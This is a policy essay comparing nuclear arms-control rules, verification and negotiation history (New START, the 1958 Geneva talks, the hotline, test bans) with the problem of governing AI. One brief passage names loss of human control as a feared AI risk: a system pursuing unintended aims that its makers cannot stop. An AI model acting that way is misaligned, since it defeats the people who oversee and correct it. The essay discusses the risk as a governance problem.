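# Nuclear arms control as a model for AI governance: writing technical rules when the threat is general and unclear

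## Background: kinds of arms-control rule and the question for AI

Arms control consists of agreements between states to limit the weapons they develop, build, deploy or use. Nuclear arms control has produced test bans, caps on missiles and warheads, inspections of civilian nuclear plants, and smaller agreements on hotlines and warnings. It also accounts for most of the world's experience in verifying arms-control agreements. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts more than fifty years of international monitoring and over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, compared with two major agreements with such requirements for all other weapons since the Second World War. That record is one reason researchers who want international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) study the nuclear case. Like nuclear negotiators, they face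 the problem that governments may agree a technology is dangerous well before anyone knows which specific acts to forbid.

### Four kinds of rule

A **technical limit**, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, restricts a measurable quantity or a listed item. The 2010 New START treaty between the United States and Russia limited each country to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers.

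An **outcome rule** prohibits a harm without specifying which actions cause it. A lease that forbids tenants to disturb the neighbours contains one. The *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests In The Atmosphere* (1963) has an outcome rule for underground tests, which prohibits a state from carrying out any that spread radioactive debris beyond its own territory but doesn't specify how deep the test must be or how large the bomb can be.

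A **general obligation** is a duty to pursue a stated aim by whatever means each state chooses. For example, Article VI of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) commits states with nuclear weapons to pursue disarmament, but sets no warhead limit or deadline. General obligations resemble outcome rules, but a state can breach an outcome rule despite its best efforts, for example if debris crosses a border. It breaches a general obligation only by failing to try, which is much harder to prove.

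A **procedural rule** is a duty to notify, consult, report or submit to review, whatever the technology does. Pilots follow one when they file a flight plan. According to the U.S. Department of State, a 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to announce in advance any missile launch that would extend beyond the launching country's territory in the direction of the other country. The agreement did not require either country to give up any missiles.

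Most treaties mix these kinds of rule. New START is known for its numerical limits, but its Article V also lets either party raise concerns about "a new kind of strategic offensive arm" in a joint commission. The drafters could not list weapons that did not yet exist, so they wrote a procedure for discussing them.

### Proxies and verification

Technical rules rarely limit the danger itself. Police cannot measure the crash a drunk driver might cause, but they can measure the alcohol in the driver's breath, so the law limits alcohol. Alcohol is a **proxy**, something measurable that a rule limits because nobody can measure the danger directly.

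Nuclear treaties rely heavily on proxies. START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, capped deployed warheads by assigning a number of warheads to each launcher and counting launchers, so the total could differ from the true number. New START counted the actual warheads on missiles, but it counted every heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20 weapons. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons aboard its bombers, so inspectors would have found nothing to count, and the negotiators picked the figure arbitrarily. Both governments accepted a count of bomber weapons that could be wrong by a factor of sixteen or more, presumably because they knew about the error and it applied to both of them.

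**Verification** means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. Under New START, each country watched the other with satellites, received regular data on the number, type and location of its weapons, and could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. At missile bases, inspectors chose one missile and counted the re-entry vehicles on it, the cones that protect warheads on their way back through the atmosphere. The host country could cover the cones to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them.

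Inspectors who look at one missile per visit do not see most of the missiles, so each government has to decide how much remaining doubt about cheating it will accept. That level is called **adequate verification**.

### Three separate doubts

Someone who calls a threat too unclear to regulate may mean that it is unclear what exactly could go wrong, which measure would make the harm less likely, or whether anyone could detect a state breaking the rule.

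Each of these doubts has arisen on its own in past arms control. Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that states banned expanding bullets in 1899. Police forces now use these bullets widely because they are less likely to pass through their target and hit a bystander. The rule was clear enough, but its drafters had misjudged the danger. With poison gas, the drafters understood the danger but chose the wrong measure. The rule in force before the First World War banned gas released from projectiles, so its wording technically allowed Germany to release chlorine from canisters at the Second Battle of Ypres. New START's limits on bombers are an example of doubt about detection. Both governments knew what a nuclear bomb does and wanted to limit the number on bombers, but an inspector at an air base would have seen empty aircraft.

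A rule can define a banned weapon by its purpose instead of its technical capability. The international ban on blinding lasers covers weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and sets no limit on a laser's power. States therefore did not have to predict how lasers would develop, but an outsider can measure a laser's power more easily than its purpose. Lamberth and Scharre nonetheless judge the ban a success so far, which suggests that a rule can hold despite weak detection when states have little use for the weapon.

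Baker also separates agreement on rules from detection, and warns that an AI treaty might fail over verification even if states could agree on its content. The nuclear record on detection is fairly encouraging. In each of the three families Baker examines (non-proliferation treaties, limits on US and Russian arsenals, and test bans), the strongest widely used system has had no known major failure, though weaker predecessors missed serious violations. Undetected violations would not appear in this record. Good detection also helps a government only if it knows which rule to write.

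A case may involve only one of these doubts, so comparing the nuclear cases with each other and with AI means considering the danger, the remedy and detection separately in each case.

### What people fear from advanced AI

A nuclear explosion happens at one place and one moment, physicists can calculate its effects, and the world saw them in Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. Fears about advanced AI are more varied. One is the misuse of AI for terrorism, sabotage or mass deception. Another is military instability, in which armed forces that rely on AI misread each other or escalate a crisis faster than leaders can follow. A third is loss of human control, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. Nobody has seen a catastrophe of this last kind, so judgements about it rest on argument, tests and smaller incidents. Even the military risk, which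 is closest to traditional arms control, does not centre on a single object. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that public discussion tends to begin with an algorithm that decides by itself to launch a nuclear weapon. Governments have found that scenario fairly easy to disavow, though they have made no formal commitment to renounce it. In the centre's view, the military effects of AI depend on how armed forces organize themselves, including their training, their doctrine and the routines they build around a new tool. Satellites that can photograph missile silos cannot detect whether staff officers habitually trust software recommendations.

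AI is also hard to define. Lamberth and Scharre compare it to electricity, and liken a treaty declaring "No AI" to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". States of that period did write rules for submarines, aircraft and gas, but these were all recognizable things. A treaty on AI has to specify which part of a general-purpose technology it covers, and critics of the nuclear comparison emphasize this difference.

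AI may also change so quickly that a rule is out of date before it takes effect. Perry World House considers this obstacle real but often overstated. It argues that military risk depends on how quickly armed forces can absorb AI, and that they absorb it slowly enough that an agreement reached now would cover capabilities still in flux for years. The argument is plausible for armies but less reassuring about misuse, because a criminal can use a new model without having to revise doctrine first.

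### The nuclear agreements

Negotiators took years to reach the first nuclear agreements. In 1958, experts met in Geneva to report on whether an international system could detect test explosions. Verification remained a major sticking point in the test-ban talks, according to a treaty summary from PNND, a disarmament network of parliamentarians. The first test ban was not reached until 1963. Several agreements from the next decades are **confidence-building measures**, modest steps such as a hotline or advance notice that are meant to prevent misreading and accidents without limiting weapons.

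| Signed or adopted | Agreement | What it does | Main kinds of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Hotline Agreement | Links Washington and Moscow directly for use in a crisis | Procedural rule |
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and underground ones that spread debris abroad | Technical limit, outcome rule |
| 1968 | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Bars further states from acquiring nuclear weapons, with inspection of their nuclear material; commits the nuclear-weapon states to pursue disarmament | Technical limit, general obligation |
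| 1971 | Accidents Measures Agreement | Requires the United States and the Soviet Union to report dangerous nuclear incidents and some missile launches | Procedural rule, general obligation |
| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Restricts US and Soviet defences against long-range missiles; the United States withdrew in 2002 | Technical limit, procedural rule |
| 1973 | Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War | Requires urgent US-Soviet consultations when a nuclear conflict threatens | Procedural rule, general obligation |
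| 1974 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Caps US and Soviet underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons | Technical limit |
| 1988 | Launch notification agreement | Requires advance notice of long-range and submarine-launched missile flights | Procedural rule |
| 1991 | START I | Caps each side at 6,000 warheads, under its own counting rules, and 1,600 launchers | Technical limit |
| 1994 | Convention on Nuclear Safety | Commits states to a high level of safety at nuclear power plants and to review by their peers | General obligation, procedural rule |
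| 1996 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Bans all nuclear explosions; has not entered into force | Technical limit |
| 2010 | New START | Caps deployed US and Russian long-range weapons; expired in 2026 | Technical limit, procedural rule |

### Nuclear arms control in 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier, and in September 2025 it proposed that it and the United States keep to the treaty's central limits for one more year. The United States did not take up the offer. In *Statement by the Secretary-General*, Guterres (2026) noted on the day the treaty expired that, for the first time in more than half a century, no binding limit applies to either country's long-range nuclear arsenal.

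The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The total has fallen since the end of the Cold War because Russia and the United States dismantled old warheads faster than states deployed new ones. SIPRI expects that trend to reverse. China, which was never a party to the US-Russian treaties, has around 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country.

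The NPT remains in force, with 191 parties, but its five-yearly review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that an early draft mentioned a successor to New START, a halt to producing material for bombs, and a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The fourth version dropped all of these, along with references to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, and gave more space to dialogue, transparency and crisis communications. Making the text vaguer did not produce agreement, because the parties still disagreed about a separate paragraph on Iran.

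In November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The five recognized nuclear powers had last affirmed this together in January 2022, and Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later. Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, writes in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the same five powers have held a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

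Donald Trump said that he and Xi Jinping also discussed AI on the same trip and agreed that guardrails for it were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). That leaves open which guardrails they meant and what would count as breaking one. Similarly, Do Hung Viet, who presided over the failed NPT conference, said that delegations there shared the goal of a world without nuclear weapons but differed on how to reach it.

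People who want international agreements on AI disagree about whether exact rules or a shared goal should come first, and both sides appeal to nuclear history. Supporters of starting with rules argue that states can comply with and verify only what has been defined. The other side argues that governments will work out exact rules only once they want the same result.

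## The 1958 talks on surprise attack, and the accident agreements that followed

In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union both feared a nuclear attack without warning and said they wanted an agreement to prevent one. Neither government had worked out which measures would help. Experts from ten countries met in Geneva that November, and after more than five weeks they had not agreed on an agenda. Over the next three decades the two governments reached several smaller agreements on accidents and misread signals, none of which limited how many weapons either could own.

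"Surprise attack" could mean a deliberate first strike that destroyed the victim's forces before they could respond. It could also mean a war that neither government had chosen, which might begin with a false alarm, a faulty machine or a pilot acting alone. In a Moscow radio talk included in TASS's *USSR Note on Surprise Attack Conference* (1958), the speaker complained that US bombers were flying towards the Soviet border with nuclear weapons, and warned that a technical fault or one irresponsible airman might have terrible consequences. A Soviet military article in the files of the CIA (1977) also describes war started by miscalculation, crew error or a breakdown in control systems as a likely form of surprise attack.

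### Killian's warning

On 2 July 1958, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a conference of experts. The next day, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote to James Killian, President Dwight Eisenhower's science adviser, to ask for a preliminary study by the end of the month (*Letter From John Foster Dulles to Killian*). Dulles wanted to know which Soviet activities inspectors should watch to get early warning of an attack, and which measures would make accidental war less likely.

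Dulles may have hoped for something like that summer's Geneva talks on detecting nuclear tests. Killian replied a week later, in *Letter From Killian to John Foster Dulles*, that surprise attack was "wholly different in kind and in magnitude" from the problem of monitoring a test ban.

He reasoned that US radar gave a few hours' warning of approaching bombers, and that observers or inspection flights inside the Soviet Union might extend that time greatly. Missiles would soon be able to reach the United States from anywhere in Soviet territory, so inspecting a limited zone would achieve little against them. Even unlimited aerial surveillance could give no more warning than a missile's flight time, about 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile and 15 for one of intermediate range. To give more warning, observers would have to spot preparations, such as crews fuelling missiles or bombers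 moving to forward bases. Such preparations show that a country is readier to fight, but they don't prove that it intends to.

Killian thought that agreed limits on weapons might help with this problem. An observer who sees fuelled missiles cannot tell an exercise from the first hours of a war. But if an agreement allowed, say, ten fuelled missiles at a time and the observer counted forty, the breach would be a warning. A technical limit can therefore be useful even if the permitted number is somewhat arbitrary, because observers can compare behaviour against it.

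Choosing such limits was a military and political matter, and Killian concluded that scientists could not do the study alone. *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, by the president's staff secretary, Goodpaster, records that Killian told Eisenhower the technical questions were "inextricably involved" with military and political ones, and that he doubted anyone could produce a meaningful study of the technical side by itself. Eisenhower was inclined to agree, and brought the State and Defense Departments into the work.

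### The report of 15 August 1958

The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) reported about a month later. The chemist George Kistiakowsky chaired it, and its seven members included General Curtis LeMay, who had built up the US bomber force, and Richard Bissell of the CIA, who ran the U-2 spy plane programme. They signed as individuals, not on behalf of their departments.

The group concluded that observation and reporting alone would give "very inadequate protection" against a massive surprise attack, particularly by missiles. Any amount of inspection might have some value, but even unlimited inspection would not be decisive. The group's technical panel had compared several kinds of agreement, and each had a serious drawback.

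| Measure | Expected benefit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Observation and reporting only | Some evidence of a coming bomber attack; less risk of accidental war | Little protection against missiles |
| Limits on bomber operations alone | Stronger signs of a coming attack | Would weaken the US air force relative to the Soviet one |
| Rules that make missiles slower to launch | Earlier warning | Extremely complex to monitor; gives an advantage to a violator |
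| Limits on the size of missile forces | Makes an attack less profitable | Needs unrestricted inspection from the air and the ground |
| Elimination of missile forces | Reduces the danger further | Needs effective monitoring and enough bombers left to retaliate |

Because the warning time gained would be so small, the group decided that an agreement should instead aim to make a surprise attack as unrewarding as possible. A government gains little from striking first if it expects enough of its enemy's weapons to survive and strike back. Limits on the attacker's forces would help, but so would better protection for the defender's bombers and missiles. The United States could improve that protection without any agreement.

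The group thought observation would do more to prevent accidental war than to prevent the deliberate attack that worried it most. If a nuclear weapon exploded without explanation, perhaps because a crew had launched an armed missile by mistake, a government that knew what the other side's forces were doing would have more reason to wait before retaliating.

The panel acknowledged in its report that it had not had time to examine controls on warheads, restrictions on navies, or the complications that allies and China would add. It also warned that inspection might give the United States and its allies a false sense of security, or miss secret forces because the inspectors were badly placed or not capable enough.

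One risk on the group's list was that the Soviet Union might exploit technological breakthroughs that nobody had anticipated when writing the agreement. The group estimated that inspections could not begin before late 1960, by which time missiles would be much more important, so an agreement that fitted the forces of 1958 would be out of date when inspections began. The report did not propose a remedy. *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian* (Minshull, 1958), written by an aide to Killian the following month, came closer to proposing one. Minshull saw no sense in designing inspections for armed space vehicles, which the United States did not have, but wanted the experts to point out that the inspection system might need to change as weapons changed.

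### The quarrel in Washington

The report implied that US experts should go to Geneva ready to discuss limits on forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the US armed services, wanted them to discuss inspection only. They argued that limits on the readiness, location or size of forces were disarmament, which was not the subject of the meeting. The State Department sided with the working group. When officials met on 19 September to settle the delegation's instructions, the Defense Department's representatives insisted on deleting three agenda items that the State Department's representatives insisted on keeping.

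The Joint Chiefs had not formally defended their position, but Minshull pieced together their case from private conversations with officers. The United States relied on great strength in a few types of weapon to deter a Soviet Union with more varied forces. An agreement that restricted only bombers and intercontinental missiles would therefore weaken the United States more. If US experts even discussed such limits, Soviet propaganda and public opinion might pressure the government into accepting them, and Congress might then cut military spending in the belief that the danger had passed.

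To the officers, a technical discussion was already a political commitment. They had heard before that talks were only technical and that politicians would decide everything later. The government had intended to stop nuclear tests only as part of a wider programme with a monitoring system. In their view, the success of the experts' talks on test detection, together with world opinion, then forced the United States to suspend testing before any monitoring existed. Killian had made a similar point about technical talks, for quite different reasons.

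The Joint Chiefs got most of what they wanted. The delegation's instructions confined it to a narrow technical and military discussion, so it went to Geneva to promote inspection without force limits, an approach the government's own working group had judged inadequate.

The CIA's *Probable Soviet Positions at a Technical Conference* (1958), a staff paper of 9 September, foresaw that Soviet delegates would refuse to separate protection against surprise attack from cuts in forces. It argued that measures against surprise attack were so broad that they covered the whole field of disarmament. The businesslike Soviet conduct in the test-detection talks was therefore a poor guide to what would happen, because those talks had a narrow subject, served an aim the Soviet Union had long pursued and required neither side to disclose military information.

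### Five weeks in Geneva

The conference opened on 10 November 1958. The Western delegations came from the United States, Britain, France, Canada and Italy, and the Eastern delegations came from the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Albania.

The Soviet government had told Washington beforehand that it was useless to consider surprise attack without some steps towards disarmament. When the talks opened, its chief delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, called for a complete ban on nuclear weapons, the closure of military bases on foreign territory and cuts in conventional forces. The Soviet side also had more limited proposals, which according to TASS included control posts at railway junctions, large ports and main roads, and joint aerial photography of a zone extending 800 kilometres either side of the line between the two alliances in Europe. A second zone would cover part of the Soviet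 Far East and a corresponding part of the United States. Photographing all of both countries would have to wait until the last stage of disarmament, when the governments trusted each other.

The chief US delegate, William Foster, kept to technical questions. According to the Soviet account, he insisted on talking about "reducing" the danger of surprise attack instead of "preventing" it. That wording was consistent with the August report, which had found no way to prevent a massive nuclear attack short of extensive disarmament.

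The delegations never settled what they were there to discuss. When they adjourned on 18 December, Kuznetsov accused the West of using the conference to prepare its own surprise attack, according to *Conference at Geneva* (The Press, 1958), a New Zealand newspaper report. He said the Western governments wanted control posts on Soviet soil to gather military information. The Soviet delegation had offered to resume on 5 January, but the West would not fix a date. The Soviet government then proposed 15 January in a note that its ambassador to the United Nations circulated there in *Question of Measures to Prevent Surprise Attack* (Sobolev, 1959), but the conference never met again.

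Western records blame the Soviet side. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, a later official history, reports that the conference made significant progress on technical issues but met Soviet resistance to inspection of military sites. Kistiakowsky, who served on the US delegation, recalled that the Soviet side treated long-range missiles as a special area and would not discuss them. Control posts at railway junctions would certainly not have addressed the missile threat.

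Each side's conduct gives some support to the other's account. The Soviet charge about intelligence had a basis, because the Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack had listed better information on the Soviet Union among the benefits of inspection and thought the United States might well gain more than its rival from any balanced arrangement. The American suspicion that Soviet proposals avoided the most dangerous weapons was also fair. Foster later attributed this to secrecy, which he thought protected Soviet missile bases about as well as armouring them against attack. Inspection would have taken that protection away, while the Soviet proposals to ban nuclear weapons and foreign bases would have removed the main sources of US strength.

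Kistiakowsky privately doubted the value of inspection even while his delegation was submitting papers in favour of it. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records him telling the president that inspection would reveal where US forces were, how ready they were and how the United States protected them. This information would give the Soviet Union a great advantage, he said, if the system then failed to warn of an attack. Kuznetsov had publicly made much the same complaint on behalf of the Soviet Union.

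Kistiakowsky also saw no way to monitor missile submarines. He and the delegation's military officers had come to believe that inspection was useful only together with arms limits, such as caps on aircraft in the air at once, total missiles, or submarines at their stations. Inspectors checking a cap would have plenty of time to see whether forces had come down to the agreed level and stayed there, instead of having to recognize an attack within minutes. Eisenhower saw the difficulties but asked what else he could do, since he had little hope for a world engaged in an all-out military build-up.

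### Why the talks failed

Missing technical knowledge is one possible explanation, and there is good evidence that it was missing. Three days before the conference closed, the US delegation's missile specialists wrote a frank review, which is preserved in the CIA's *Participation in Geneva Surprise Attack Discussions* (1959). They had argued throughout about whether inspectors could report a missile launch quickly and reliably enough for the warning to be useful. Nobody had tested aerial search against real missile sites. US intelligence could not tell them whether Soviet missiles would be fixed or mobile, which made it hard to design inspections for either.

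A committee of scientists reached a similar verdict in a memorandum that Killian sent to the State Department in April 1959 (*Letter From Killian to Herter*). The committee warned that false alarms from an inspection system might raise the tension it was meant to reduce. Full inspection seemed to require tens of thousands of staff, so the committee suggested examining random samples, as factories do. It also thought the United States should have understood more clearly, before the conference, what it wanted and what each measure would do.

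But the Geneva talks deadlocked over the agenda before these gaps could stop them. In their review, the missile specialists remarked that for real working sessions with the Soviet side they would have needed a good hand computer, graph paper and logarithm tables. Incomplete knowledge had not prevented the test-detection experts from reaching agreement that summer. Both sides accepted the question those experts were asked, and they agreed on a report even though it relied on an estimate that soon proved too optimistic.

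Disagreement over the aim explains the deadlock better. Both governments wanted to avoid being attacked, but this did not help them choose between measures. The United States sought warning and information. The Soviet Union sought the removal of US nuclear weapons and bases from around its borders, and its delegates told the West that they would not discuss monitoring by itself. The US government had no single aim either, as the quarrel over the delegation's instructions showed. In March 1959 the Joint Chiefs were still resisting. Twining (1959), in *Memorandum From Twining to McElroy*, conveyed their view that officials should study limits on readiness only to counter other countries' proposals.

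The two explanations are connected, because a government cannot easily decide whether it wants a measure without knowing what the measure will do. The CIA believed that Soviet leaders had probably not decided whether an effective inspection system would be in their interest. Killian's committee recommended finding out whether inspection alone was as harmful to the Soviet Union as the Soviet delegates implied. With more knowledge, the two governments might have found a bargain that suited both, but they might equally have confirmed that none existed.

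Later events also suggest that a lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle. US satellites began photographing Soviet territory in 1960, which made observation much easier, but the first limits on long-range missiles came only in 1972.

At a meeting on 30 January 1959, Foster said the talks had shown what the Soviet Union valued and therefore where the United States might bargain, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among John Foster Dulles, Department of State Officials*. He reported that the participants agreed it would be useless to resume on the same narrow technical basis. Dulles did not expect detailed agreements to bring large cuts in weapons, because confidence had to come first, but he thought safeguards against surprise attack might help build that confidence.

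### Agreements on accidents and misread signals

The governments eventually accepted agreements on accidents and misunderstandings, the part of the problem where the 1958 working group had thought observation most useful. Neither government would gain from a war that started by mistake, and they could reduce that risk without opening their missile bases.

The **hotline** came first. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev had his final acceptance of terms read out on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. The agreement's annex specifies a telegraph circuit running through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a radio circuit through Tangier, and teleprinters at each end. Each government must keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its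 leader. The leaders decide for themselves what counts as an emergency, whether to send a message and whether to tell the truth in it. The negotiators could be exact because they were specifying a communications link and did not need to agree on what might cause a war.

President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline in June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the US Navy ship *Liberty* during the Arab-Israeli war. He told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that US carrier aircraft were flying to the scene to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war, though nobody can show that they would have. The hotline helped less when the two governments actually disagreed. President Jimmy Carter used it in December 1979 to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but Soviet troops stayed for nine more years.

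The 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement was meant to address the causes of accidental war. Each party promises to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its arrangements against the accidental or unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons. This obligation is general and very weak. The agreement doesn't specify any locks, codes or procedures, and a government that considers its existing arrangements good enough can comply by leaving them alone. Specific requirements would have been hard to write without each side revealing how it controlled its weapons.

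The duties to notify are firmer. Each government must announce certain missile launches in advance. It must also immediately report any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and must report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems or signs of interference with those systems. These reports are required only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, which each government judges for itself. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the parties are to use the hotline when a situation needs prompt clarification.

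The record on false alarms is not encouraging. In November 1979 data from a training exercise got into the live US warning system, which showed a large Soviet attack. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter about it days later. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported US missile launches that had not happened, and the outside world learned of it only in the 1990s. Arguably the wording of the 1971 agreement covered neither case, since a computer error is not an unidentified object. Governments also have a reason to hide such failures, because admitting one reveals a weakness in their defences. It is hard to establish whether the agreement led either country to improve its safeguards, as both had reasons of their own to do so.

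The **Incidents at Sea Agreement** of May 1972 has a better record. US and Soviet warships had spent years following, crowding and threatening each other. In 1967 the US destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement requires ships to obey the international rules against collisions and to stay well clear of formations. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other navy's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. The navies also warn of exercises that could endanger shipping or aircraft, and meet every year to review complaints.

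The agreement specifies no minimum distance between ships. The two sides set up a committee to consider whether fixed distances would be workable, but never adopted any. What counts as "well clear" depends on speed, weather and what each ship is doing, so an experienced captain's judgment is better than a treaty definition. Although distance is easy to measure, the governments could leave out a limit because both navies already knew what dangerous seamanship looked like and met each year to discuss doubtful cases.

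US officials reported far fewer serious incidents after the agreement. Better relations in the early 1970s probably helped, but officials were still reporting the improvement in the early 1980s, when relations were bad again. The agreement applies on the high seas, which leaves a gap at the coast. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two US warships in the Black Sea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own and the United States said its ships had a right to cross.

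In September 1987, the US and Soviet governments agreed to set up the **Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers**, offices in Washington and Moscow with a dedicated link between them. US senators had earlier proposed centres where American and Soviet officers might work side by side in a crisis. The governments chose a narrower arrangement in which each runs its own centre to pass on the notifications that other agreements require, including those on missile launches. Either government may also send voluntary messages as a gesture of goodwill, but leaders still use the hotline in an emergency.

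The two countries have used these centres steadily, exchanging more than 25,000 notifications under New START alone. This shows that the channel works, but it is weak evidence on whether the channel has prevented a war. The channel has also proved durable. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of long-range missile launches under the separate agreement of 1988. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and its government said it had sent the United States an automatic warning through the centres 30 minutes earlier. The US Defense Department confirmed receiving notice. The warning gave US officers a reason not to mistake the launch for an attack on NATO, but it did not protect Dnipro.

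## The nuclear test bans, and the explosion left undefined

A few months before the surprise attack talks stalled over their agenda, another group of East-West experts met in Geneva to discuss a ban on nuclear tests and agreed on a report in just over seven weeks. A test explosion sends waves through the air, water or ground, so the experts knew what to look for, but they had to work out how small an explosion their instruments could detect. Negotiators later argued over how many inspections a government should allow and, in the 1990s, over whether a blast equal to a few pounds of TNT should count as a nuclear explosion.

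Radioactive fallout had made a ban urgent. In 1954, fallout from a 15-megaton US test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The governments could name the act to forbid even though they disagreed about what the ban was for. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) recounts that the Soviet Union proposed a ban as an end in itself, while the Western powers wanted it only as a first step towards wider disarmament.

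### The Conference of Experts

The conference ran from 1 July to 21 August 1958. President Eisenhower had called such studies "necessary preliminaries" to carrying out political decisions. Soviet officials took this to mean that a ban would follow, while US officials wanted to find out whether a ban was feasible. Scoville reports in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article the CIA later released, that this dispute took up the first two days. The Soviet delegation then asked for a day's delay, evidently to get instructions, and accepted a technical agenda.

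The experts saw little difficulty in identifying most kinds of test. Explosions in the air produce sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris, and underwater instruments can pick up even small ocean explosions 10,000 kilometres away. A deep underground test produces only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The experts accepted one way to tell the two apart. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. Background noise easily hides this first movement, so identifying small explosions takes many stations.

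The number of stations therefore depended on the size of explosion they had to identify. A US study found that identifying 90 per cent of one-kiloton events (a kiloton equals 1,000 tons of TNT) would take about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 stations on land and ten ships, which would identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more, and the conference adopted a system along these lines. The threshold was five kilotons because a tolerable number of stations could identify explosions of that size, not because anyone had argued that a four-kiloton test was harmless.

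Even this system would leave 20 to 100 events a year that might be explosions of five kilotons or more, and inspectors would have to visit the sites. The experts did not settle who would send them. The Western side wanted every suspicious event inspected, and the Soviet side wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member.

The Soviet scientists made real concessions, accepting 15 to 20 staffed posts on Soviet territory, sampling flights with foreign observers aboard, and the principle of inspection. According to Scoville, many in the US delegation had expected the Soviets to seek a system that was easy to cheat, but they pressed for one that could detect explosions as small as one kiloton. He concluded that the Soviet Union did not intend to test secretly at the time.

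### Hardtack II

Eisenhower then offered to suspend tests for a year from 31 October, and all three nuclear powers hurried to finish the tests they had planned. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) counts 37 events in Hardtack II, the American series in Nevada.

Until then seismologists had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test of 1957. Hardtack II added two well-recorded explosions, of 5 and 19 kilotons. US seismologists then lowered their estimate of Rainier's seismic magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. Because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, even this small reduction meant that many more earthquakes resembled an explosion of a given size.

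In January 1959 the chief US delegate, James Wadsworth, told his Soviet counterpart that the Geneva system would reach its 90 per cent standard at about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, estimated that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year could be mistaken for a five-kiloton explosion. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, theorized that a country could also hide a test through **decoupling**, which means setting off the bomb in an underground cavity large enough that the surrounding rock shakes only gently. This might shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300.

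A US review panel was less pessimistic. It thought a tenfold reduction was more realistic, and that more seismometers at each post would largely restore the system's original ability. In *Memorandum From Killian to Eisenhower*, Killian passed on these findings and warned that nobody could give a firm estimate for underground tests without more experiments. He thought any monitoring system might at most make cheating very costly and very uncertain.

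The Soviet side at first refused to consider the new data because the seismometers were not the model specified in Geneva. Its scientists' better objection was that the American averages included stations 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from the explosions, where the Earth's structure weakens seismic waves, and this lowered the magnitudes. A joint working group met in late 1959 and ended with separate Soviet, British and American statements. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) describes how the scientists disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and data.

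The American correction proved much less accurate than the estimate it replaced. Romney had expected 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that could be mistaken for nuclear tests. By the early 1970s, according to Richards and Zavales, seismologists knew that the number was about zero. Richards and Zavales judge that the Geneva network, which nobody built, would have performed about ten times better than the United States was asking for in 1963.

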